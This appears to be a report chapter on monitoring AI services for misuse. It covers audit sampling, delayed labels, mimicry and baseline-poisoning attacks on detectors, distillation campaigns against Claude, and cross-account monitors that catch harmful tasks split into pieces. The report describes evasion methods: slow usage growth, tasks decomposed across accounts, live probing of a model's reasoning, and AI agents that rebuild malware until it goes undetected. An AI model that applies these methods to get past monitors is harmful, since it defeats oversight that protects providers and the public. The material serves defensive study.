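A monitor can look very accurate when tested against labels that cover only what was caught. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyze company data, includes a task about couriers who steal orders at a simulated delivery business. Following a suggestion in its instructions, GPT-6 Astra labeled past couriers as thieves if the company's risk engine had deactivated them or its staff had confirmed a theft. The model it built reached an AUC of 0.932 against those labels. That figure partly measures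 how well the model agrees with the old risk engine. According to the benchmark's analysis, this history is reliable for couriers who were caught but not for those who weren't.

### Substitutes for disputes

**Random audits.** A provider can give every session a known chance of review, whatever its score. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) explains that randomly chosen cases are a smaller but representative sample of all the traffic, so an error rate measured on them is unbiased. The measured rate is generally biased when the model's own decisions determine which cases get labels, as happens when a provider reviews only alerts.

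Reviewing only a monitor's alerts won't reveal the harm it missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) tested an AI model's labels for LinkedIn job postings and estimated about 22 missed cases for every false positive. The study covered job postings rather than attacks, but reviewing only the flagged postings would have found none of the missed cases.

When harm is rare, random audits take many reviews to find it. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million sessions a day, the monitor missed ten of 100 harmful ones. Reviewers drawing at random from the unflagged sessions would need about a million reviews to find one of those ten. Showing with confidence that harm is rare also takes many reviews. If *n* random audits find nothing, the provider can be 95 percent confident that the harmful share is below *r* once (1 − *r*)^*n* falls to 0.05. For a share of 1 in 10,000, that takes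 about 30,000 audits, or 2,500 hours of work at five minutes each.

Auditing more heavily where missed harm is likely finds it with fewer reviews. Suppose eight of the ten sessions missed each day are among the 50,000 that scored just below the alarm threshold. Auditing a random 1 percent of these would take 500 reviews a day, enough work for about five people, and would find two or three harmful sessions a month. The provider has to count each one as 100 in its estimate, because each had a 1 in 100 chance of selection. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when scores determine which cases get audited, an estimate that ignores this can stay wrong no matter how many audits there are.

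Audit results also become outdated. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes letting a model approve payments on its own only where random audits support it. In one example, 6,643 audits with an average age of 15 days had found 85 frauds. Assuming the fraud rate hadn't risen since the audits, its statistical upper limit was 1.906 percent, just under the permitted 2 percent, so the model could approve payments alone. If the rate could have risen by 0.01 percentage points a day, the limit would be about 2.06 percent and people would have to review those payments. Deng also proves that without some assumption about how fast risk can change, no amount of past evidence can guarantee the current rate.

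More auditing can reduce the total review workload, but too much increases it. In Deng's simulations on a set of online payments, people had to review 27.0 percent of all payments at a 5 percent audit rate, because there was too little evidence to automate more. The workload fell to 23.2 percent at a 10 percent audit rate, then rose to 37.6 percent at a 30 percent rate because the audits themselves took so much time. The best rate for an AI service would be different, but the same tradeoff should apply.

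The results of AI audits are also harder to confirm than those of bank fraud checks. A bank can ask the cardholder whether a payment was genuine, but someone who reads an AI session has only the text, and an honest sales email can look just like the first message of a scam.

Staff can plant test cases by imitating attacks from test accounts, then count how many the monitor catches. They know the correct labels at once, and they can include harm too rare for audits to find. If the monitor catches 40 of 50 planted attacks, its detection rate for that kind of attack is probably between 66 and 90 percent. But the result covers only attacks that staff thought of.

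Planted cases can also be easier to spot than real ones. In another *Argo-Bench* task, agents looked for fraud at simulated storefronts. The 98 fraudulent storefronts were exactly those whose refunds the simulator had inserted, which gave agents a shortcut. *Argo-Bench* therefore doesn't treat success on the task as evidence that the method would work on real fraud. An AI provider should check that its test accounts don't share a creation date, a payment method or some other trait that a monitor could learn.

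When a provider discovers a new scheme, it can search its old records and correct the labels. In the stolen-key case, this would relabel three weeks of apparently ordinary customer activity as examples of an attack. Relabeling requires keeping detailed records for months, which conflicts with users' interest in having their conversations deleted. It also corrects only cases that resemble schemes the provider has since discovered.

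**Reports from victims and other companies.** A security company investigating a break-in may find the attacker's tools, an exposed server or a stolen key, and pass the evidence on. Anthropic's September report includes a suspected Russian espionage group that redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to deliver malware, a method Microsoft had reported on in July. Such a report gives a provider a lead that didn't come from its own monitor. These reports are still selective, because victims report attacks they notice and security companies publish the ones that interest them. Anthropic describes its own published cases as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse.

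A provider can also reduce the number of labels it needs by first training on unlabeled histories. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the payments company Ant International that was pretrained on 24.5 million unlabeled payment histories. It learns to match the earlier part of each history with a summary of the later part. The incorrect summaries it must rule out come from customers with similar numbers and amounts of payments, so it has to detect finer habits, such as switching cards after a payment is refused. On one payment business, the pretrained system did better with 76 examples of fraud than the same model without pretraining did with all 732. Both versions also used a full set of labels to choose settings, so the real saving was smaller. AI providers have plenty of unlabeled histories, but nobody knows yet whether the habits in them distinguish misuse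 from normal use as well as payment habits distinguish fraud.

### Testing in time order

A test can make a monitor look much better than it would have been in use if the monitor was trained on records later than those it is tested on. This can happen with the usual method, which splits past records at random into a training set and a test set. If a new attack scheme starts on Monday and continues on Tuesday, the split can put Tuesday's attack in the training set and Monday's in the test set. The classifier then recognizes Monday's attack because it was trained on Tuesday's, data that would not have existed yet in actual use.

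Splitting by date is better but still not enough when labels arrive late. Suppose labels take 30 days to arrive, and engineers train a model on sessions from days 1 to 40 and test it on sessions from days 41 to 60. On day 40, the provider would have had labels only for sessions up to day 10, so the training data includes 30 days of labels that would not have been available. For a fair test, engineers must record when each label arrived as well as when the session took place, and train only on labels that had arrived by the training date.

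Deng follows this rule. On one data set, Deng trained the model on days 0 to 41, set thresholds on days 42 to 69, and tested it on days 70 to 181, hiding each audit result until its delay had passed. Identity numbers can also reveal the label. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues removed card numbers from the classifier's inputs because it could otherwise learn that a card was fraudulent and easily detect that card's later payments, even though a real bank would already have blocked the card.

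When engineers test a model on past data, each session that was later reclassified needs two labels. They should train the model on the label the provider had at the time and score its predictions against the best label available now. If they used the corrected label for both, the model would train on the findings of an investigation that hadn't happened yet.

Engineers also want to know how well a monitor is working before the labels arrive. Prati and de Faria count each pending case according to its estimated probability, so a payment with a 30 percent chance of being fraudulent counts as 0.3 of a fraud until its label arrives. In their experiments, this corrected the measured detection rate in some real settings but only partly corrected precision. Early labels can also mislead if one kind arrives faster, as happens when disputes come in before the waiting period for genuine payments ends.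 *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a similar, commonly used estimate typically makes a model look better than it is once the relation between behavior and fraud has changed.

Even a test in strict time order can favor the old monitor, because past reviewers looked mainly at what it flagged. If the new monitor flags sessions that nobody checked and engineers count those as false alarms, they may reject it for finding harm that the old one missed. Engineers can compare the two more fairly by running both on live traffic for a few weeks and having reviewers check a random sample of each one's alerts without knowing which monitor raised them.

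## Adversaries who imitate normal users

Attackers who know that a monitor looks for unusual behavior may use mimicry, which means shaping harmful activity to fall within the baseline. For example, a thief with a stolen API key might work only during the owner's office hours, use the owner's usual model and keep daily spending close to the owner's. Tests on past attacks provide little evidence of how well a monitor detects mimicry, because those attackers may not have known what it measured.

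### From hijacked programs to bank transfers

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied a detector called pH. It monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things such as open a file or start another program. During training, pH learns which runs of six calls are normal for each program. Afterward, it treats unfamiliar runs as anomalies and slows the program down.

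Wagner and Soto started with a published attack on a file-transfer server. pH detected this attack, so they looked for a version that it would not detect. They found a sequence of about 135 calls, of which eight did the damage and the rest only made the sequence look familiar. The sequence contained no unfamiliar runs, so a more sensitive alarm setting would not have detected it.

The disguise limited what the attacker could do, though. The original attack used three calls that the server never made in normal use, and two of those gave the attacker a live command line. The disguised version had to avoid all three, so it performed one action fixed in advance, adding a secret administrator account.

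The experiment covered one attack, one server and one detector. Wagner and Soto compared the disguised attack's sequence with the baseline but didn't run the attack. They concluded that the risk was real but couldn't tell how large it was. They advised designers to keep the baseline as narrow as possible and to record what each action is applied to. Because pH ignored those details, opening a harmless library file looked the same as opening the password file.

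In 2018, Carminati and colleagues simulated a mimicry attack on Banksealer, the system that ranks bank transfers for analysts. The simulated attacker knew how Banksealer worked and knew each victim's past transfers, and chose amounts and times that would steal as much as possible while keeping the transfers low in the ranking. Comparing customers' running totals had been the best way to find small daily thefts, but it hardly helped here because the attacker also stayed below the limits on those totals.

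The results depended on how many of roughly 10,000 planned transfers the attacker made. When the attacker made all of them, analysts who reviewed as many top-ranked transfers as there were frauds found 85 to 88 percent of the frauds. When the attacker made only one in a hundred, analysts who reviewed the top 1 percent of the ranking found about a fifth of the frauds, and had to review the top 5 percent to find them all. But the more cautious attacker stole about a hundredth as much. These figures are for customers with plenty of history, who were harder to imitate than those with few transfers.

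Personal baselines also make mimicry more work, because the attacker has to study each victim. If the whole bank shares one baseline, the attacker can calculate the safe limits once and use them on every customer.

### How much an undetected thief can take

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) tested mimicry against six detectors. They had two sets of real transfers from the same banking group, one from 2012–13 and one from 2014–15, each covering more than 50,000 customers. Neither set contained known frauds, so the researchers again added artificial ones. They trained the detectors on four months of the later set and attacked them in the fifth month. Each detector flagged the 1 percent of transfers it rated most suspicious, about as many as the bank's staff could check.

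The simulated attackers controlled their victims' accounts and used their own detector to rule out transfers that looked risky. The least informed attackers had only an old set of bank data and one month of each victim's transfers. Others also had the bank's training data or knew which features its detector used. The best informed had an exact copy of the bank's detector.

Without such a copy, attackers got 60 to 100 percent of their attempted transfers past the detectors, according to the study's summary, though the detailed results include a few lower figures, down to 45 percent. The researchers also tried three plans, worth €4 million, €16 million and €24 million. The table shows the results for the largest, which was five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 victims.

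| Detector | Attempted transfers missed, least informed attacker | Victims for whom the bank caught at least one transfer | Stolen by the least informed attacker | Stolen by the best informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 62% | 68% | €8.1 million | €7.7 million |
| Neural network | 88% | 22% | €14.0 million | €18.2 million |
| XGBoost (another method based on decision trees) | 87% | 26% | €13.4 million | €17.6 million |
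| Logistic regression (a simple weighted sum) | 98% | 5% | €16.2 million | €23.2 million |
| Anomaly detector combined with a random forest | 84% | 36% | €11.8 million | €6.6 million |
| Banksealer | 75% | 26% | €11.7 million | €5.3 million |

The best-informed attacker was never caught, because it made only transfers that it knew would pass. But it stole only about a third of the planned €24 million against the random forest, and only 22 percent against Banksealer. In both cases it stole less than the least-informed attacker, who took more risks. So a detector can miss every fraud and still prevent most of the loss, because the frauds must be small or rare enough to look normal.

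How well imitation works depends on the size of the transfers. Banksealer let the best informed attacker carry out 97 percent of the €4 million plan, which used transfers of €2,500, but only 22 percent of the plans with transfers of €10,000 or €15,000. In effect, it limited the size of each transfer but not the number of small ones. The random forest was better against small transfers. With 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim, it caught at least one for 93 percent of victims, although 63 percent of the attempted transfers got through.

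Partial knowledge of the detector helped attackers surprisingly little. The least informed attacker got 85 to 89 percent of transfers past the neural network, and one who knew the features it used got 85 to 93 percent past it. A bank therefore gains little by hiding which features it uses, but it should guard the trained detector carefully.

Carminati and colleagues think that few real thieves would use the method, because bank data are hard to get and a thief who is caught can go to prison. They also acknowledge that the frauds were artificial and that both data sets came from the same bank. Because real banks can train on more data and retrain regularly, the study may underestimate their defenses. As in the 2018 study, the comparison between detectors is more reliable than the exact figures.

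### Moving the baseline

A patient attacker can also change what counts as normal if the baseline updates itself, which is called baseline poisoning. Carminati and colleagues warn that if a detector retrains on transfers that appear genuine, undetected frauds could shift it and make it miss further frauds, but they did not test this.

Suppose an AI provider keeps a baseline of daily requests for each account. Every night it updates the baseline to 90 percent of the old value plus 10 percent of that day's count. It raises an alarm when a day's count is more than 1.5 times the baseline. The owner of one account makes 100 requests a day. A thief with the owner's key adds just enough requests to make the account's total grow by 3 percent a day.

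| Day | Total requests | Baseline before that day | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 100 | 150 |
| 30 | 243 | 188 | 282 |
| 60 | 589 | 453 | 680 |
| 90 | 1,430 | 1,100 | 1,650 |

By day 90 the thief is making 1,330 requests a day and has never triggered an alarm. That day's total of 1,430 requests is more than nine times the first day's threshold of 150. Over the 90 days, the thief makes about 36,700 requests, compared with at most 4,500 if the threshold had stayed at 150. Any baseline that follows recent use has this weakness, including a moving 30-day window like Cloudflare's.

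One defense is a second baseline that moves more slowly. Suppose each new day's total counts for 1 percent of this baseline and the alarm is set at twice the baseline. The alarm goes off on day 28, when the total reaches 229 and the slow baseline is still at 114. By then the thief has made about 1,600 requests. But a thief who knew about the second baseline could poison it too. Growth of 1 percent a day would never trigger either alarm, though the total would take 90 days to grow about 2.4-fold. Over a year, it would grow 38-fold.

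A cap on total growth closes that gap. The provider compares current use with the last level someone confirmed as legitimate, and raises an alarm when use reaches twice that level. In the example, this happens on day 24, after the thief has made about 1,100 requests. Slower growth only delays the alarm. The thief can avoid it by staying just under 100 requests a day, so the cap limits the theft but doesn't necessarily reveal it.

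Both defenses inconvenience honest customers whose use is growing. A customer whose use doubles every eight weeks, roughly the pace of paid token use on OpenRouter in 2026, would reach the cap every eight weeks. The same customer would trigger the slow baseline after about 15 weeks, and then every day until someone reset it. With 10,000 such customers, the cap would produce about 180 alarms a day, enough to occupy two reviewers if each alarm took five minutes. A cap at four times the confirmed level would halve the alarms, but the thief in the example could make about 5,600 requests before reaching it.

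The response to the alarm matters more to these customers than the alarm itself. An email asking the owner to confirm the growth takes a minute to answer. Automatically refusing further requests could take a company's app offline just as it becomes popular. The email can expose someone who has stolen the account, but not an owner who is misusing it.

### The campaigns to copy Claude

The best-documented cases of people hiding large-scale misuse among ordinary AI traffic involve distillation, or training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms don't allow competitors to distill Claude. The company also doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

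In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of harvesting Claude's answers through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. The companies reached Claude through proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the harvesting with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

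Many of the requests looked harmless individually. One prompt Anthropic cites asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which an honest customer could easily write. The prompt became suspicious only because tens of thousands of variations came from hundreds of coordinated accounts, a pattern a monitor can discover only by linking the accounts.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch quickly. If a provider resets its baselines after a release because it expects everyone's behavior to change, a harvester's switch may look normal too. Comparing accounts with others that have also switched would help only if most of those accounts were honest.

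The reported volumes then rose sharply. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), which describes a letter Anthropic sent to a US Senate committee in June, reports that operators linked to Alibaba had about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, using about 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million. Anthropic had banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly shifted to a second group. The September report also attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same three months, and more than 12 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Some of the increase since February may reflect better detection.

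Dividing the volumes by the number of accounts shows how thinly the traffic was sometimes spread:

| Activity, as Anthropic describes it | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | Up to about 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
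| Moonshot forwarding its customers' requests, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Fewer than 6 |

An office worker could easily make 26 requests a day. An average of 860 would stand out on a personal account, but not on one that runs an app. Individual accounts probably vary widely around these averages.

Moonshot's traffic would have been particularly hard to tell from normal use. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently sent some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Real people had written the requests for their own work, so the content was ordinary. A monitor would have to detect the forwarding itself, for example from the accounts' connections or payment details.

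#### Who was responsible

The harvesters' identities are Anthropic's attributions, made with high confidence from internet addresses, request data, infrastructure and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Its reports summarize this evidence but don't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't fully check it.

When Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and the allegations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Anthropic later also accused SenseTime of harvesting.

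The Chinese government has rejected similar accusations from US officials. After the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July, China insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled the model. In September, China's commerce ministry said the US accusations had no basis in fact or law (Caixin, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*, 2026).

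The dispute matters much more for deciding whom to punish than for designing a monitor, since thousands of accounts that replace one another after bans pose the same problem whoever runs them. Like the set of 832 banned accounts, the reports cover only what Anthropic caught, so a more careful imitator might not appear in them.

### What imitation costs the attacker

Harvesting requires a huge number of requests, so a baseline can make it more expensive. If a monitor had held Alibaba to 26 exchanges per account per day, its busiest day would have required about 115,000 accounts instead of 3,500, or about 33 times as many. How much this hurts harvesters depends on the price of an account. A harvester who loses one may just open another with a false identity or a stolen payment card, which is less of a deterrent than the prison sentence a bank thief risks with every attempt.

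Providers can make this imitation harder. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. Claude also now summarizes its internal reasoning before answering, which makes a copied transcript less useful for training another model. The two defenses reinforce each other, because a harvester who gets less from each exchange needs more exchanges and therefore more accounts.

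Some harvesters avoid the limits on volume by buying other people's conversations. Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included users' exchanges with Claude that apps and routing services had recorded and sold. Real users had made those requests, so SenseTime didn't need to imitate them. Other harvesters switch to easier targets. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up. It then turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker.

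Attackers also risk being detected while they experiment if they can do it only on the live service. Wagner and Soto found their disguised attack in a few hours because they had the detector on their own computer. One of the labs that Anthropic investigated tested on the live service, sending Claude more than 12,000 requests that each used a different technique to make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. A burst of thousands of failed attempts is unusual, so a monitor has its best chance of stopping such a campaign at this stage.

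AI can also make it easier for attackers to adapt. Anthropic reports that the suspected Russian espionage group that redirected hotel guests' traffic used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. Anthropic argues that attackers can now, at least in theory, change their tools faster than defenders can write new detection rules. This worked against products the group could test repeatedly, but a provider's account monitor is harder to test this way if the attacker loses an account with each failure.

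Imitating a normal user barely slows some kinds of harm, because they take only a few requests. Suppose a baseline allows 50 extra requests a day on a stolen account. Collecting a million answers through that account would take about 55 years. Writing 5,000 scam emails, one per request, would take 100 days, which might be slow enough to spoil the scam. But a person who needs ten answers to plan an attack could get them all on the first day.

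High volume doesn't always reveal misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, more than 4,700 fake personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 real people, who believed that everyone on the apps was human. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. An honest companion service might well produce the same number of messages at the same times of day, so the studio had no reason to slow down. The deception was in how the studio advertised the apps, and no single exchange revealed how it made money from them.

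In another case, a customer of a reseller spent about an hour using Claude to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The work could have contributed to medicine or, if misused, to weapons. Anthropic's biology classifier did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The reseller's account might have looked unusual as a whole, since it served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days, but the hour spent on the application would not have stood out.

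A bank can tolerate some thieves who successfully imitate normal customers, because they can take only so much money while staying within the baseline. Misuse of an AI model has no similar limit when one ordinary-looking session may give a person everything they need. Anthropic concluded from this and similar cases that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users it has vetted.

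## Linking activity across accounts, and the limits of doing so

Criminals sometimes divide their activity among many accounts, forming what investigators call a fraud ring, so that no single account looks unusual. Suppose 40 people apply for credit cards over a few months. Each reports a plausible income, spends modestly and pays the first bills on time, so none stands out from the baseline for new customers. But the 40 applications list only three phone numbers, and all the cardholders manage their accounts from the same two phones. An investigator who confirms fraud on one card therefore has good reason to check the other 39.

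A bank can look for rings by linking each account to its devices, addresses, phone numbers and payment cards, then finding accounts that share any of them. A rare detail is much stronger evidence than a common one. Suppose the odds that two accounts belong to the same person are one in a million before the bank looks at any details. If a mobile network puts 1 percent of all customers behind one internet address, sharing that address multiplies the odds by at most 100, to 1 in 10,000. If only two of the bank's million accounts use a particular device, they are about as likely as not to have the same owner. If the bank gave every shared detail the same weight, it would link thousands of strangers who had used the same airport Wi-Fi.

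AI providers can look for the same kinds of links, and needed them to uncover the campaigns Anthropic described, which aimed to harvest Claude's answers. But card thieves usually have to receive goods or money somewhere, so a delivery address or a bank account may connect cards that otherwise have nothing in common. Someone who collects an AI model's answers through 40 accounts can combine them on a private computer without the provider seeing.

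### Adding up weak evidence

Linked accounts may also behave in a way that is only slightly suspicious. If each account's behavior is *L* times as likely under misuse as under honest use, and the *n* accounts are independent pieces of evidence, then

odds of misuse after = odds of misuse before × *L*ⁿ.

The table starts from a probability of 1 in 100,000 that the group is a misuse campaign and sets *L* to 1.5.

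| Accounts that behave this way | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 3% |
| 30 | 66% |
| 40 | 99% |

No provider would investigate an account over evidence as weak as that in the first row. Thirty such accounts would justify a careful review, and forty would probably justify suspending them.

The calculation fails badly when the accounts resemble one another for an innocent reason. Suppose 30 small shops install the same customer-service plug-in, which sends identical instructions to the model and repeats failed requests late at night. The accounts look alike because they share a plug-in, so the provider has one piece of evidence rather than 30. The probability of misuse is still 0.0015 percent, and the figure of 66 percent is more than 40,000 times too high. If the 30 accounts used six unrelated plug-ins, the correct figure would be about 0.01 percent.

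The calculation is also valid only if the provider grouped the accounts by something other than the behavior being counted, such as a shared payment card. Suppose 2 percent of honest accounts and 3 percent of misused ones are active mainly at night, which again makes *L* 1.5. Among a million honest accounts, 20,000 fit this pattern, so a monitor that groups accounts by it can easily find 30 that are all honest.

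Accounts in the group that don't have the habit are evidence against misuse. If 60 percent of misused accounts and 40 percent of honest ones are active at night, each daytime account cancels out one nighttime account. A typical ring would then need about 150 accounts to provide as much evidence as the 30 in the table.

### Remembering one account's requests

A stateful monitor stores earlier requests and evaluates new ones together with them. The simplest kind tracks a single account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. They asked a model for help with each step, including cover letters and interview answers, and an honest applicant might make any of those requests.

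Researchers built a benchmark from difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refused to answer, using a program to split the questions into harmless-looking parts. They scored classifiers by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. An off-the-shelf safety classifier that read one prompt at a time scored 0.60 on the parts and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering. After the researchers trained it on examples of both, it scored 0.76 on the parts and 0.89 on the jailbreaks.

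The researchers then judged whole users, each with between 10 and 400 past requests. A monitor that reads only a user's latest requests misses harmful ones once enough ordinary requests have followed them, so the researchers gave a language model each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old. AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users with the larger of two models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller one. Users who mixed in many ordinary requests still caused considerably more false positives. The method also depends on the provider being able to trace all of a person's requests to one stable account.

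### Grouping similar requests from different accounts

In 2025, attackers used Claude Code against about 30 targets. They divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic uncovered it by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, cite this case as the reason for a monitor that does the same automatically, across accounts and while the work is still going on. It handles each request as follows:

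1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A standard monitor does only this.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system compares the embedding with the center of each existing cluster of similar requests, whichever accounts they came from. The request joins the closest cluster and moves its center slightly. If no cluster is close enough, the request starts a new one.
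4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, without exact duplicates, and adds up the *k* highest scores.
5. If the total is high enough, and at least *k* earlier entries are somewhat suspicious individually, a language model reads the new request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries. It then decides whether to refuse the request. The same happens if the new request looks suspicious by itself but not suspicious enough to refuse at once.

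Suppose the standard monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.9, and a cluster goes to the model in step 5 only if its scores total more than 2. Five requests from five accounts, with scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, would each pass the monitor. They total 2.2, so the model would read them together.

Clusters also keep the method fast. If a million past conversations form 5,000 clusters, the system makes 5,000 comparisons for each new request instead of a million. Only a small share of requests reach step 5, and Brown and colleagues found that about 99 percent of traffic had almost no added delay.

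Adding up the highest scores favors large clusters, though, because they have more chances to contain high scores. If 1 percent of honest requests score at least 0.4, a cluster of 50 honest requests will usually contain at most one such request, but a cluster of 5,000 will contain about 50. The customers of a popular app could therefore trigger step 5 repeatedly. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't prevent this if the app inserted a different customer name into each request. The model in step 5 would have to detect that the requests came from strangers using the same product.

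#### Results on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on hacking exercises that a group of AI agents had split among separate conversations. For each harmful conversation, they mixed in either 10 or 100 harmless ones from coding agents and web chats. They counted an exercise as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
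|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful, several settings | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter about false positives | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Standard, same false positive rate | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser | 85% | 4.3% |
| 100 | Standard, same detection rate | 85% | 9.0% |

The stateful monitor also acted sooner. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, Brown and colleagues' measure of the slowest detections fell from 37.2 harmful steps with the standard monitor to 25.4 with the stateful one. An attacker can still do a lot in 25 steps, but the earlier refusals stopped some campaigns before their most damaging stages.

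Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the gap is 6 to 12 percentage points in the first setting and about 11 in the second, which uses a different false positive rate. It does show that detection becomes harder for both monitors. Detection in real traffic would be much harder still, because the share of harmful sessions would probably be far below 1 in 100. Both monitors ran on a small model from April 2025, so newer models may do better.

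Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that related requests could land in neighboring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the system to consult several nearby clusters and keep only the strongest evidence from each. They also found, to their surprise, that the monitor helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who tried them reused similar wording after switching accounts. But they acknowledge that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the tasks can still complete some of them.

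#### Harm within one conversation

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, by Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), tests whether monitors raise the alarm at the right time. Its dataset contains about 6,200 conversations between users and AI agents, and a single model wrote nearly all of the text. The researchers marked a window in each harmful conversation, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the moment it carried out the overall goal. They tested 17 monitor configurations and allowed each to flag up to 10 percent of harmless conversations.

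On tasks that users had split into parts, most configurations flagged 78 to 96 percent of the harmful conversations, but the first flag fell inside the window in only 14 to 50 percent of them. Most of the others came too early, often during preparation that had not yet caused harm. Blocking a user at that point would be hard to justify, but a cross-account monitor could still record the score and wait for evidence from other conversations.

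Pramod and colleagues also found that reading the full conversation doesn't help if the monitor checks the wrong part of it. When the harmful instruction was hidden in something the agent read, such as an email, a monitor that checked the requests for harmful intent scored an AUC of 0.52, close to guessing, while one that checked the agent's actions in the same history scored 0.985.

The 2025 benchmark tells the monitor which requests came from the same user, and the 2026 benchmark gives it each conversation separately, so neither tests whether a monitor can connect different accounts.

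### When nothing connects the accounts

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask what a monitor can do if an attacker's accounts have no detectable connection. Suppose three new accounts each ask for a different, harmless piece of code. They could belong to three strangers, or to one person who combines the pieces into something harmful. If the requests, times and connection details are identical in both cases, a monitor that relies on them can't tell the cases apart. A better language model can't solve this, because the text doesn't show who receives the answers.

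In the earlier calculation, a request that is equally likely from an attacker and an honest user has an *L* of 1. Multiplying 30 such values still gives 1, so the provider learns nothing from the additional accounts.

#### The cost of blocking

Sun and colleagues calculate the best result that any monitor could achieve. They give it generous abilities, including a perfect record of every request, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of which piece each request supplies. Their first theorem makes these assumptions:

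- Completing a harmful task requires several pieces, and there is no other way to complete it.
- Honest users ask for the same pieces, and the monitor can't tell which request for a piece will contribute to the harmful task.
- Each request counts toward only one piece of one task.
- The attacker fixes the plan in advance and asks for each piece once.

Suppose a task needs three pieces, for which honest users make 9, 20 and 50 requests. Blocking any one piece stops the task, and the first is the cheapest to block. There are ten requests for it, one of them the attacker's. The monitor can stop the task for certain only by blocking all ten, which turns away nine honest requests. If it tosses a coin once and blocks all ten on heads, it stops the task half the time and turns away 4.5 honest requests on average. In general, the lowest possible rate of attack success is

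max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*),

where *B* is the average number of honest requests that the monitor blocks. *D* is the number of honest requests for the cheapest piece, added up over all the tasks the monitor has to protect. Here *D* is 9, so blocking 4.5 honest requests gives a success rate of 50 percent.

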